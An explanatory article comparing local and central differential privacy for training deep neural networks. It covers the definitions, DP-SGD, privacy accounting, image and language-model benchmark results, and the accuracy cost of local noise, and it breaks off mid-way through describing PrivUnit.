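# Local differential privacy for training deep neural networks without a trusted curator, compared with central differential privacy

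## What do local and central differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 so that organisations could publish something useful about a group, such as a count or a trained model, without exposing the people in it. The computation adds random noise, so nobody who sees the result can be sure what any one person contributed.

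The computation here is the training of a deep neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that learns a task from examples. A hospital might want a network that spots tumours in scans, and a phone maker might want one that sorts photographs. Each needs images from thousands of people, who will want to know who can see their images without any privacy protection. The curator is the party that collects the data and trains the model. Patients may well trust the hospital as curator, since it already holds their scans, but phone owners have less reason to trust a manufacturer with their photo library.

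Central differential privacy suits the hospital. The curator collects the raw images, adds noise during training and releases only the noisy result. Local differential privacy suits the phone maker. Each phone randomises its owner's data before anything leaves the device, and the curator trains on the randomised data. *The Local Model*, a guide from the open-source privacy project OpenDP, treats the two as threat models. In the central model, people place all their trust in the curator, while in the local model they are protected even if the curator actively tries to breach their privacy.

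### The central guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For the hospital, D could be the archive with one patient's scan in it, and D′ the same archive with a different scan in its place. M is the whole training procedure, and S is any set of networks it could produce. The probabilities come only from the noise inside M. The privacy budget, ε, caps how much more likely any outcome can be under one dataset than under its neighbour. The cap applies in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. A smaller ε means more privacy, and if both ε and δ were zero, the output could not depend on the data.

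The term δ allows small violations of the cap. People often describe it as the probability that something goes wrong, but Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who writes the blog *Ted is writing things*, calls this a shortcut that is not always accurate. A curator who picked one of 50,000 records at random and published it in full would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000. A serious guarantee therefore needs a δ well below one over the number of people. Guarantees with δ = 0 are called pure differential privacy.

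Papers also differ on what "differ in one record" means. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) adds or removes a record. Others replace one record with another, so both datasets have the same size. This replace-one version is called *bounded differential privacy*, and the US standards agency NIST notes in its glossary that it allows a curator to publish the exact size of the dataset without noise. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a budget of ε under add-or-remove becomes at most 2ε under replace-one. Comparisons of budgets across papers have to account for this factor of two.

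Both guarantees cover only the consequences of contributing one's data. They don't stop people from learning general facts. If the hospital's network shows that a certain shadow usually means cancer, anyone who holds a patient's scan with that shadow can infer that the patient probably has cancer, whether or not the scan was in the training data.

### The local guarantee

In the local model there is no dataset to speak of, only one person's data v on one device and a randomiser R that turns v into a message. R satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible inputs v and v′ and any message z,

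Pr[R(v) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(v′) = z].

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, obtain the local guarantee by applying the central definition to a database with a single record. Any two such databases are neighbours, so the condition is very demanding for images. A photograph of a passport and a photograph of a blank wall must produce any given message with nearly the same probability, because the definition doesn't take into account how different two inputs are.

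Google, Apple and Microsoft have used local differential privacy to collect usage statistics, such as browser home pages and popular emoji, which is far simpler than training a neural network.

### What a given ε allows

When δ = 0, an output can multiply an attacker's odds between two possibilities by at most e^ε. The possibilities might be that the hospital's archive contains Anna's scan or someone else's, or that a phone holds image v or image v′. The limit follows from Bayes' rule, by which the odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. The table shows the highest level that the attacker's suspicion can reach from three starting points.

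| ε | Odds grow by at most | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.5, an attacker who had no idea still has very little idea. At ε = 2, a hunch can become a reasonable bet. At ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94% (Desfontaines, *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*). At ε = 8, the guarantee alone no longer rules out near-certainty, even for an attacker who started with a suspicion of 1%. These are upper limits that hold even if the attacker knows every record except the target's. Real attackers usually know less and may be much less successful.

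Choosing an acceptable ceiling is a judgement, which Pathiraja and Reiter propose that data holders make in terms of odds and then convert to ε. They take the attacker's odds that a person has some sensitive trait if that person is in the data, and divide them by the odds if the person is not. In their illustration, the data holder allows a release to at most double this ratio for an attacker who starts with it at 1, meaning that the attacker thinks participation is unrelated to the trait. For an attacker who starts with it at 0.1, the data holder tolerates a tenfold rise, since the ratio still ends no higher than 1. Because they use add-or-remove neighbours, the odds between two possible values of a participant's record can grow by a factor of e^(2ε), so a cap of two gives ε ≈ 0.35. Their calculation assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else do not change with the target's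 presence or data, which is reasonable for a large archive of unrelated patients but doubtful for a small one full of relatives. They note that the literature recommends ε below 1, although practitioners often go higher.

### One randomised bit

The simplest local method, randomised response, is older than the definition of local differential privacy. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed that people answering sensitive survey questions give the false answer with some probability. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe a version in which respondents tell the truth with probability 2/3, which corresponds to ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. For a general ε, randomised response on a yes/no bit reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise.

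At ε = 0.5, the method reports the truth with probability 0.62 and the falsehood with probability 0.38. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, the largest that ε = 0.5 allows.

Suppose 10,000 patients each hold one bit, whether they have a tumour, and 3,000 of them do. On average, 1,867 of those 3,000 will report yes, and so will 2,643 of the 7,000 who have no tumour. That makes 4,510 yes reports, most of them false. A curator who sees one patient's yes should raise the probability that the patient has a tumour from 30% to 41%, and the patient can credibly deny having one. The curator can still estimate the total by knowing how the randomiser works. If nobody had a tumour, about 3,775 people would still report yes, and each true case adds 0.245 to the expected count. Subtracting 3,775 from 4,510 and dividing by 0.245 gives 3,000. In any one survey, the estimate will typically be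 off by about 200 patients.

At the same ε, the true answer is reported less often when there are more options. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) describes a rule for K options that reports the true one with probability e^ε/(K − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. For an image label with ten classes, ε = 0.5 gives a true report only 15% of the time. Cyffers uses the example of a choice among 3,790 emoji, where ε = ln 3 yields a wrong answer 99.92% of the time and a 75% chance of the truth requires ε of about 9.3. She takes this as a sign that a value of ε that looks alarming for one bit can be less so for rich data. However, an attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two emoji would learn the answer almost for certain at ε = 9.3.

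### Noise, repeated releases and post-processing

The usual way to protect a numerical result is to add noise. The amount depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most it can change between neighbours. One patient can change a count of tumours by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of about three patients. The method works because moving the peak by 1 changes the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^(1/2), which is e^ε.

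Under local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its own data, and the definition compares any two possible inputs, so the sensitivity is the full width of the input range. *Securing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi, 2024) uses the example of a value between −1 and 1, which gives a sensitivity of 2. At ε = 0.5, each device must add Laplace noise of scale 4 to a number whose magnitude is at most 1. This noise causes the accuracy gap between the local and central models.

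Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, is the standard choice for long lists of numbers. Its tails fall so fast that, far enough out, the ratio between two shifted curves exceeds any e^ε, and the small δ allows for those rare outcomes. The advantage is that the noise depends on the straight-line length of the change in the list, while Laplace noise depends on the sum of the sizes of the changes in all entries. Network training uses much longer lists, but suppose a list has 10,000 numbers and one person can shift each by 1. The sum of the changes is then 10,000 and the length is 100. At ε = 0.5, Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of about 28,000 per entry, against roughly 970 for Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵ under the textbook formula.

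When the same data is used more than once, the privacy budgets add up, a rule called composition. If a patient reports the same bit twice with fresh randomness at ε = 0.5 each time, two yes answers each multiply the curator's odds that the true answer is yes by 1.65, or by e^1 ≈ 2.72 in total. After a hundred such reports, the curator could take the majority answer and be right in about 99 cases out of 100. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues therefore define a local algorithm as one in which the budgets of all the questions put to one person sum to no more than ε. Cyffers gives Apple's first deployment as an example of a company neglecting this sum. It allowed a budget of 16 per day, so a week's reports could total 112. Budgets don't add up across computations that use different people's data, because each person's data is used only once.

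Post-processing a private output causes no further privacy loss, as long as the curator does not use the raw data again. A hospital that publishes a noisy count of −1 can round it up to zero without weakening the guarantee. The rule matters more in the local model, where a phone maker that has received each randomised image and label once can train ten different networks on them, for as many passes as it likes, within the original privacy budget.

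### The unit of privacy

The meaning of ε depends on what may differ between neighbouring datasets, a choice NIST calls the *unit of privacy*. OpenDP gives the example of taxi trips. A guarantee for each person hides whether someone took any taxis, while a guarantee for each trip hides any single journey but may reveal roughly how many the person took. If nobody takes more than ten trips, the weaker per-trip guarantee needs only a tenth of the noise at the same ε.

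For images, the gap between the guarantee for one pixel and the guarantee for the whole picture can be enormous. Suppose a phone applies randomised response with ε = 0.5 to each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 black-and-white picture. The report for one pixel can shift the odds between black and white by a factor of at most 1.65. By composition, the reports for all the pixels can shift the odds between two pictures that differ in every pixel by a factor of up to e^392, so the picture as a whole has no meaningful protection. To give the whole picture ε = 0.5 this way, the phone would have to divide the budget by 784 and report each pixel truthfully with probability 0.50016, barely better than a coin toss. Composition also applies across pictures, so someone who contributes ten pictures, each with a guarantee of ε = 0.5, has a personal guarantee of ε = 5.

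A budget can also cover only the label, as in label differential privacy, which treats the image as public. Cyffers objects to small budgets obtained this way because, if a model predicts the label well from the remaining data, those data are sensitive too. She thinks the scope of a budget deserves more scrutiny than its exact value, and the pixel example supports this view.

### From local to central, and why not back

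A local guarantee implies a central one with the same ε. Suppose each person's device applies an ε-local randomiser, and two datasets differ only in one person's record, Anna's. The devices randomise independently, so the probability of any full set of messages is the product of the individual messages' probabilities. When we divide this probability under one dataset by its value under the other, every factor cancels except the ratio for Anna's message, which is at most e^ε. Training a network on the messages is post-processing, so the trained network has the same guarantee. This argument uses replace-one neighbours. Under add-or-remove, the arrival of Anna's message would reveal that she took part, unless people who stay out also send a random message.

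Treating the local and central budgets as equal can understate the protection that local noise gives against outsiders. If each of n devices adds Gaussian noise to its message and outsiders see only the sum, they see the combined noise too, and Cyffers puts the central budget at about ε/√n. A local ε of 8 across 10,000 people would then give a central ε of roughly 0.08 against anyone outside the server. Against the server, which sees each message, the guarantee is still only ε = 8.

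Central differential privacy does not imply local differential privacy. A hospital that collects raw tumour bits and publishes their count with Laplace noise satisfies the central definition but not the local one, because each patient sends their bit unprotected. A given message then has probability 1 under one input and 0 under the other, and no finite ε bounds that ratio. A thief who breaks into the server, or an employee who abuses access, gets the raw bits. A patient told only that their data is "protected by differential privacy" therefore does not know whether the hospital holds their raw bit. *Models Matter* (2025), a study of how to explain differential privacy to the public, found that existing explanations fail to set accurate expectations, because what people can expect depends on which model the organisation uses.

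### Where a network exposes data

An image classifier processes a picture in layers, starting with convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, the network's adjustable numbers, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches a pattern such as an edge or a curve. The last convolutional layer's output, written as one long list of numbers, is the feature vector. Fully connected layers then combine all the entries of that list in weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, to produce one score for each class.

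Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in its scores. For each example, the computer calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the error would rise or fall as each weight increased. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many small batches of examples. Each gradient depends on the picture that produced it, and its sensitivity is unbounded unless its length is limited. The standard central method, DP-SGD, therefore clips each gradient to a maximum length before adding noise.

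A device might randomise the picture itself, the feature vector or the gradient. The last option fits federated learning, in which the server sends the current network to the devices, each device computes an update on its own data, and the server combines the updates and repeats the cycle. The pictures stay on the phones, but federated learning alone satisfies neither local nor central differential privacy, because nothing limits how much an exact update depends on the data behind it. The designers have to add noise, and Cyffers stresses that the same noisy run can have two very different privacy budgets. A central budget covers only the sequence of networks that the server releases and gives no protection from the server itself, whereas a local budget covers every message that each device sends.

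## How well does training work with a trusted curator?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is ordinary network training with clipped gradients and added noise. It loses little accuracy when the network can first learn from similar public images, but a good deal when it can't. Most later work uses the form given in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). This method adds noise at every update, where clipping limits the effect of any one training example. Adding noise only to the finished weights would be simpler, but nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the weights over thousands of updates, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

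### One update, step by step

Suppose a hospital has an archive of 60,000 scans. To update the network once, it does the following:

1. It puts each scan in the batch with probability q, independently of all the others. With q = 0.01, a batch holds about 600 scans.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every scan in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient g to a maximum length C by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
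4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
6. It adds the privacy cost of the update to a running total, and stops training before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Because each scan's gradient is clipped, adding or removing one scan moves the sum of the gradients by a distance of at most C. The hospital uses this bound, called the sensitivity, to decide how much noise to add. Clipping only the batch average would not guarantee this bound, because one scan with a huge gradient could still swing the average. Lowering C reduces the noise but distorts the direction of the update. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

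The noise in step 4 doesn't depend on how many scans are in the batch, so it is smaller relative to the gradient when the batch is larger. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, with a total budget of ε = 4. With batches of 256, the noise was 17 times as long as the averaged gradient. With batches of 4,096, it was a little over half as long, even though the larger batches needed a σ of 2.49 instead of 0.88 to stay within the budget. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the noise was still five times as long as the gradient with batches of 4,096, so harder tasks need larger batches and more data.

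### Why a secret random batch saves privacy

If Anna's scan enters each batch with probability q = 0.01, then on average 99 updates out of 100 don't use it, and an attacker who sees an update cannot tell whether it did. This strengthens the privacy guarantee, an effect known as amplification by sampling. If an update satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for the scans in its batch, it satisfies differential privacy for the whole archive with a budget of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and a failure term of qδ. For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the budget falls from 1 to 0.017.

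Privacy amplification depends on the attacker not knowing who was in the batch. If an attacker knew that a particular update used Anna's scan, only the unamplified guarantee would protect her in that update. The formula also assumes that the hospital picks each scan independently. Abadi and colleagues assumed this in their analysis, but for efficiency they instead shuffled the data and split it into fixed-size batches.

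Even at 0.017 per update, the privacy loss adds up. With σ = 4, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, adding the budgets over 10,000 updates, or 100 passes through the training data, gives an ε in the hundreds. The strong composition theorem, a tighter rule from earlier work, gives 9.34. The moments accountant, a method invented by Abadi and colleagues, gives 1.26 for the same training run.

The accountant tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under one dataset and its probability under the neighbouring dataset. Because of the noise, this loss varies from update to update, and it is often small and sometimes negative. Simply adding up the per-update guarantees treats every update as the worst case, but 10,000 bad draws in a row are practically impossible. The accountant instead computes α(λ) = ln E[e^(λ·loss)] for each update, over a range of values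 of λ. These quantities can safely be added across updates, and the total converts into a guarantee through δ = min over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε). The resulting ε grows roughly with q√T, where T is the number of updates, so four times as much training only about doubles it. In the example, ε is 2.55 after 400 passes.

Later accountants are tighter still, which complicates comparisons between papers. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a better accountant can make an identical training procedure look like an improvement, and asks researchers to report which accountant they used. Trial runs also use privacy budget. If a hospital trains ten networks on the same scans with different settings and publishes the best one, the simplest correct accounting adds up all ten budgets.

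### What the hospital's patients have to trust

Abadi and colleagues designed their method to protect against an attacker who knows the training procedure, can read every weight in the finished network (for example, by extracting the model from a phone), and may control every training record except the target's. The guarantee covers the published network. It also covers every intermediate version, because each noisy sum is private on its own.

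Like any central guarantee, this one doesn't protect patients from the hospital, which computes the exact gradients, knows who was in each batch and draws the noise. A hospital that logged the noise could subtract it. Patients therefore rely on the hospital to run the procedure as described and keep the batches secret. They also have no practical way to check from the finished network that the hospital added any noise.

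### The first results

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, without public data. A separate noisy step compressed each image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers, which were then fed to a small network with one hidden layer. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the network classified 90% of the test images correctly at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. MNIST is an easy dataset, so a loss of eight points at ε = 0.5 is substantial. LATENT, a 2019 method that needs no trusted curator, has a claimed accuracy of 91 to 96% at ε = 0.5, which would put the local model ahead of this central result.

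Abadi and colleagues reported 67%, 70% and 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 4 and 8, with δ = 10⁻⁵. They took the convolutional layers from a network they had trained on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public data, and used DP-SGD to train only the fully connected layers. The same setup without noise reached about 80%.

### Image benchmarks today

CIFAR-10 is still the usual benchmark, and the best-known results without public data come from Google's DeepMind. In 2022 it showed that DP-SGD could train much deeper networks than people had thought. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's accuracies of 56.4% at ε = 1, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8 as its baseline. The same kind of network gets above 95% without privacy.

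Mokhtari and colleagues added two medical datasets to bring their tests closer to cases where people need privacy. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays, and EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of retinas with varying degrees of damage from diabetes. The researchers score models on both datasets by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. The networks they train without public data include ScatterNets, which begin with fixed mathematical filters and so have fewer layers to learn under noise.

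The table combines their results with those of DeepMind and of *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025), which introduces a variant of DP-SGD that updates the weights using only the largest entries of the noisy gradient. The CIFAR-10 rows use different networks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset, measure and δ | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
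|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy, 10⁻⁵ | None | 56.4% | 69.2% | 81.4% | over 95% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy, 10⁻⁵ | ImageNet or web images | 94.7% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| CheXpert, AUC, 10⁻⁶ | None | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CheXpert, AUC, 10⁻⁶ | ImageNet | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| EyePACS, AUC, 10⁻⁵ | None | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| EyePACS, AUC, 10⁻⁵ | ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

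In public pretraining, the curator first trains the network on images that need no protection, such as ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, and then adapts it to the private images with DP-SGD. The network already recognises edges, textures and shapes, so it has much less to learn from the noisy updates. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained network fine-tuned at ε = 1 is 13 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch at ε = 8.

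The gain from pretraining is far larger on ImageNet itself, which has a thousand classes. At ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% accuracy training from scratch, and the best earlier result they cite is 39.2%. DeepMind (2022) reached 86.7% at ε = 8 by fine-tuning a model pretrained on another dataset.

CIFAR-10 makes this approach look better than it is, however, because its pictures of things like cats and lorries look much like those in ImageNet or on the web. One of the large image models that Mokhtari and colleagues tested scores almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 without seeing any of its training images, so a high score after private training is weak evidence that the private training helped. The same model, again without seeing any training images from the dataset, gets an AUC of 59% on CheXpert and 51% on EyePACS.

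On the medical datasets at ε = 3, public data adds about 13 points on EyePACS but almost nothing on CheXpert. Mokhtari and colleagues tuned the ScatterNet further on CheXpert, with changes that included better normalisation and larger batches. It then reached 82.2% at ε = 3 without public data, about the same as their best pretrained models. Several techniques that helped DeepMind on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on X-rays and either didn't help or made results worse on retinal images.

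The small gap between private and non-private scores in CheXpert's first row is also a little misleading, since the ScatterNet does not score far above 80% even without noise. The best private results that Mokhtari and colleagues list for CheXpert come from models pretrained on a larger public dataset, ImageNet-21K. They reach 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 93.7% for the best non-private result. A hospital with a suitable public dataset would therefore lose several points of AUC to privacy, and a hospital without one could lose much more.

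The benchmark's definition of privacy protects one entry of the dataset, so the guarantee for each patient also depends on what counts as an entry. CheXpert's X-rays come from 64,540 patients, with about three and a half X-rays per patient. If an entry is one X-ray, a patient with four X-rays has a guarantee of ε = 4 in the column marked ε = 1.

### Noise at the softmax layer

Rao and colleagues report far better accuracy than any of the figures above for models trained from scratch. They treat the labels as public and protect only the images. This suits cases where the labels are already public, such as when a health registry publishes the diagnoses. In many hospitals the diagnosis is the most sensitive part, and their method would not protect it.

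Most image classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. During training, Rao and colleagues replace each image's probabilities p with a random draw p̃ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that sum to one. The distribution's parameters are r·p + α, so a larger r makes p̃ follow p more closely, and the privacy budget determines how large r may be. The trainer computes the error from p̃ and the true label, then updates the weights as usual, without clipping the gradients or adding noise to them.

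A standard ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with public labels has a reported accuracy of 82.96% at ε = 1, 88.17% at ε = 4 and 88.61% at ε = 8, all at δ = 10⁻⁵. Without privacy, the network reaches 92.35%. The previous best result with public labels, by Monir and Ghinita in 2024, was 78.37% at ε = 4. DP-SGD reaches 73.5% at the same ε, but it also protects the labels.

This is a central method, although "end-to-end" in the title might suggest otherwise. The trainer holds the raw images and feeds them through the network unprotected. The claimed guarantee limits what someone could learn about one training image from the finished model.

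That guarantee is doubtful. Rao and colleagues argue that the update only post-processes the noisy probabilities, so it causes no further privacy loss. But calculating how each weight affected the error also requires the values inside the network, which come from the raw image. In a single-layer network, the gradient for one class's weights is the image multiplied by one number, the error signal for that class. The Dirichlet noise changes that number but not the pattern of pixels. Someone who knew the other images in the batch and saw the weights before and after the update could recover the image, except for its overall brightness scale. DP-SGD prevents this by clipping each image's gradient and adding noise to every entry of the sum.

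Their use of batch normalisation is a separate problem. This technique rescales the values inside a network using averages over the whole batch, so each image affects the outputs for all the others. Mokhtari and colleagues rule it out for DP-SGD because it makes bounding the effect of a single image impossible. The proof by Rao and colleagues limits how much an image can change its own probabilities, but does not account for its effect on the rest of the batch.

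This does not show that an attacker could recover training images from the finished network, which is harder than reading a single update. But the proof does not establish ε = 4, so the 88.17% cannot be compared with the DP-SGD results. Until someone repairs the proof or the method, DeepMind's 73.5% is the safer figure for training from scratch at that budget.

### A large language model trained from scratch

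DP-SGD also works on text, where it has had its largest demonstrations. In *VaultGemma*, Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model entirely with DP-SGD, without public pretraining. The privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), about a page or two of English.

A noise multiplier of only 0.61 was enough for this run because each batch was a tiny sample of the training data. The data held 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, and each batch had about 518,000 sequences. A given sequence therefore had a chance of about 1 in 25,000 of being in any one batch, and the model saw it about four times across 100,000 updates. The team also avoided the mismatch between shuffled batches and the theory by picking sequences independently. They then padded or cut each batch to a fixed size,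 which their privacy accounting allows for.

The ε = 2 guarantee applies to each sequence separately, but a long document spans many sequences, and one person may have written thousands of documents. The team's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so adding the budgets gives an ε of up to 14 for a sequence that appeared seven times. δ is roughly one over the number of sequences, although the usual advice is to keep it well below that.

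Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it answered 52% correctly, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 11%, compared with 40%. Its overall performance was close to that of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its developers describe the gap as about five years of progress. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss in free writing. On science topics, VaultGemma's average factual accuracy score was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

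## Why does local noise cost more accuracy?

A trusted curator adds noise once, to the total. Under local differential privacy, every device adds its own noise, so a total over 60,000 people contains 60,000 separate errors. Many of these cancel out, but the error that remains grows with the square root of the number of people, while the curator's noise stays the same size. When the data are long lists of numbers, such as images or gradients, the local noise can be larger than the average being estimated.

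### One bit per person

Suppose 60,000 patients each hold one bit recording whether they have a tumour, and a researcher wants to estimate the share who do at ε = 0.5. Under randomised response, each patient reports the true bit with probability p = 0.622 and the opposite bit with probability q = 0.378. To correct for the false reports, the researcher subtracts q from the share of patients who report a tumour and divides the result by p − q.

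Each report has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.235, whatever the patient's true bit, so the average of 60,000 independent reports has a standard deviation of √(0.235/60,000) ≈ 0.0020. Dividing by p − q = 0.245 to get the estimate increases this to 0.0081. The estimate is typically off by 0.8 percentage points, or about 485 patients.

A trusted curator counts the tumours exactly and adds one draw of Laplace noise. At ε = 0.5, this noise has a standard deviation of 2√2 ≈ 2.8 patients, or 0.000047 as a share of 60,000 patients. The local error is 171 times as large.

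The ratio of local to central error grows with the number of people, n, because local error shrinks as 1/√n and central error as 1/n. At ε = 0.5 the ratio is about 0.7√n, which gives 17 for 600 patients and 1,700 for six million. For 60,000 patients it is about 171, so the local method would need about 1.8 billion patients (60,000 × 171²) to match the central method's error.

For a single bit this may still be good enough. If the patients are a random sample from a larger population and 30% of them have a tumour, sampling alone causes an error of about 0.0019. The central noise is 40 times smaller than this sampling error, so it adds almost nothing to the curator's total error. The local noise is four times larger than the sampling error. The effective sample size also measures the loss, as the number of unrandomised answers that would be equally precise. For a bit that half the patients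 hold, 60,000 randomised responses at ε = 0.5 have an effective sample size of about 3,600.

A better randomiser can't avoid this kind of loss. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, prove that for ε up to about 0.66, local privacy cuts the effective sample size from n to at most 4ε²n. They consider two populations with slightly different shares of tumours and ask how well the server can use the messages to distinguish them. A local randomiser must produce each message with similar probability for every input, so the two populations produce similar messages. When ε is small, each message carries roughly ε² times the evidence of a raw record, so n messages carry roughly as much evidence as ε²n raw records.

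The constant in the bound is loose. At ε = 0.1 the bound allows up to 2,400 effective patients out of 60,000, whereas randomised response achieves about 150. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals n, so it is uninformative. The bound is still useful for its scaling, because it shows that a researcher who halves a small ε needs about four times as many people for the same accuracy.

Local noise reduces accuracy more when values have no fixed range. Duchi and colleagues show that if a quantity has limited variance but can occasionally be huge, the best possible squared error falls only in proportion to 1/√(nε²), compared with 1/n without privacy. Halving the squared error then takes four times as many people instead of twice as many. Devices therefore need to clip values to a fixed range before randomising them.

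### From one bit to a million numbers

Training a network means averaging lists, whether of pixels, features or gradient entries. Suppose each device holds a list of d numbers, treated as a vector of length 1, and the server wants the average of n such vectors. The usual measure is the squared error, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true average. Ignoring constants, the best methods achieve:

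- **Local:** d / (n · min(ε, ε²))
- **Central:** d · log(1/δ) / (n²ε²)

Both errors grow with d, because the noise has to cover every direction in which a person's vector might point. The local error again shrinks as 1/n, while the central error shrinks as 1/n². Because of the minimum in the local formula, doubling ε quarters the local error when ε is small but only about halves it when ε is large.

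Constants matter in a real training run, so suppose d = 1,000,000, the size of a modest network's gradient, with n = 60,000 and ε = 8. Under central privacy, replacing one person's vector moves the average by at most 2/60,000. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the curator needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 times that distance, or 0.00002 per entry. (The 0.60 comes from an exact calculation. The textbook formula, √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, gives 0.61, but its proof covers only ε below 1.) Over a million entries, the noise has a length of 0.00002 × √1,000,000 = 0.02. The average of unit vectors is at most 1 long, so the noise is about 2% of the largest possible signal.

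PrivUnit is the best one-round local method. *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (Asi, Feldman and Talwar, 2022) gives a formula for its squared error, which at ε = 8 is about 0.133d per person, or 133,000 for d = 1,000,000. Averaging over 60,000 people reduces the squared error to 2.2, which corresponds to noise of length 1.5, while the signal's length is at most 1. A server that ignored every message and guessed zero would have a squared error of at most 1.

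The table gives the length of the noise for 60,000 people, on the same scale, where the longest possible average is 1.

| Numbers per person | ε | Local noise (PrivUnit) | Central noise (Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

Real averages are shorter than 1 because people's vectors point in different directions, so the noise is larger relative to the signal than in the table. But a network can still learn when the noise is longer than the signal, if the signal is concentrated in a few directions. The noise spreads evenly over a million directions, so it contributes only about 0.0015 in any one direction chosen in advance.

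The central figures also rely on the small δ. Laplace noise, which needs no δ, would have a length of about 5.9 in the million-number example at ε = 8, worse than the local result. Allowing a δ helps local methods much less. Asi and colleagues point out that any local randomiser with a small δ can be turned into one with δ = 0 while changing its messages with probability only about δ.

### How PrivUnit works

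The obvious local method has each phone add noise to every number it holds. With a million numbers and ε = 8, a phone using Laplace noise would send a vector with a Euclidean length of about 354,000 to convey one of length 1. Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵ would reduce that to about 1,200. PrivUnit, which Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, reduces it to 365 and doesn't require a δ.

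It does this by sending a random direction that leans slightly towards the true one. Each phone starts with its vector v, of length 1, and takes these steps:

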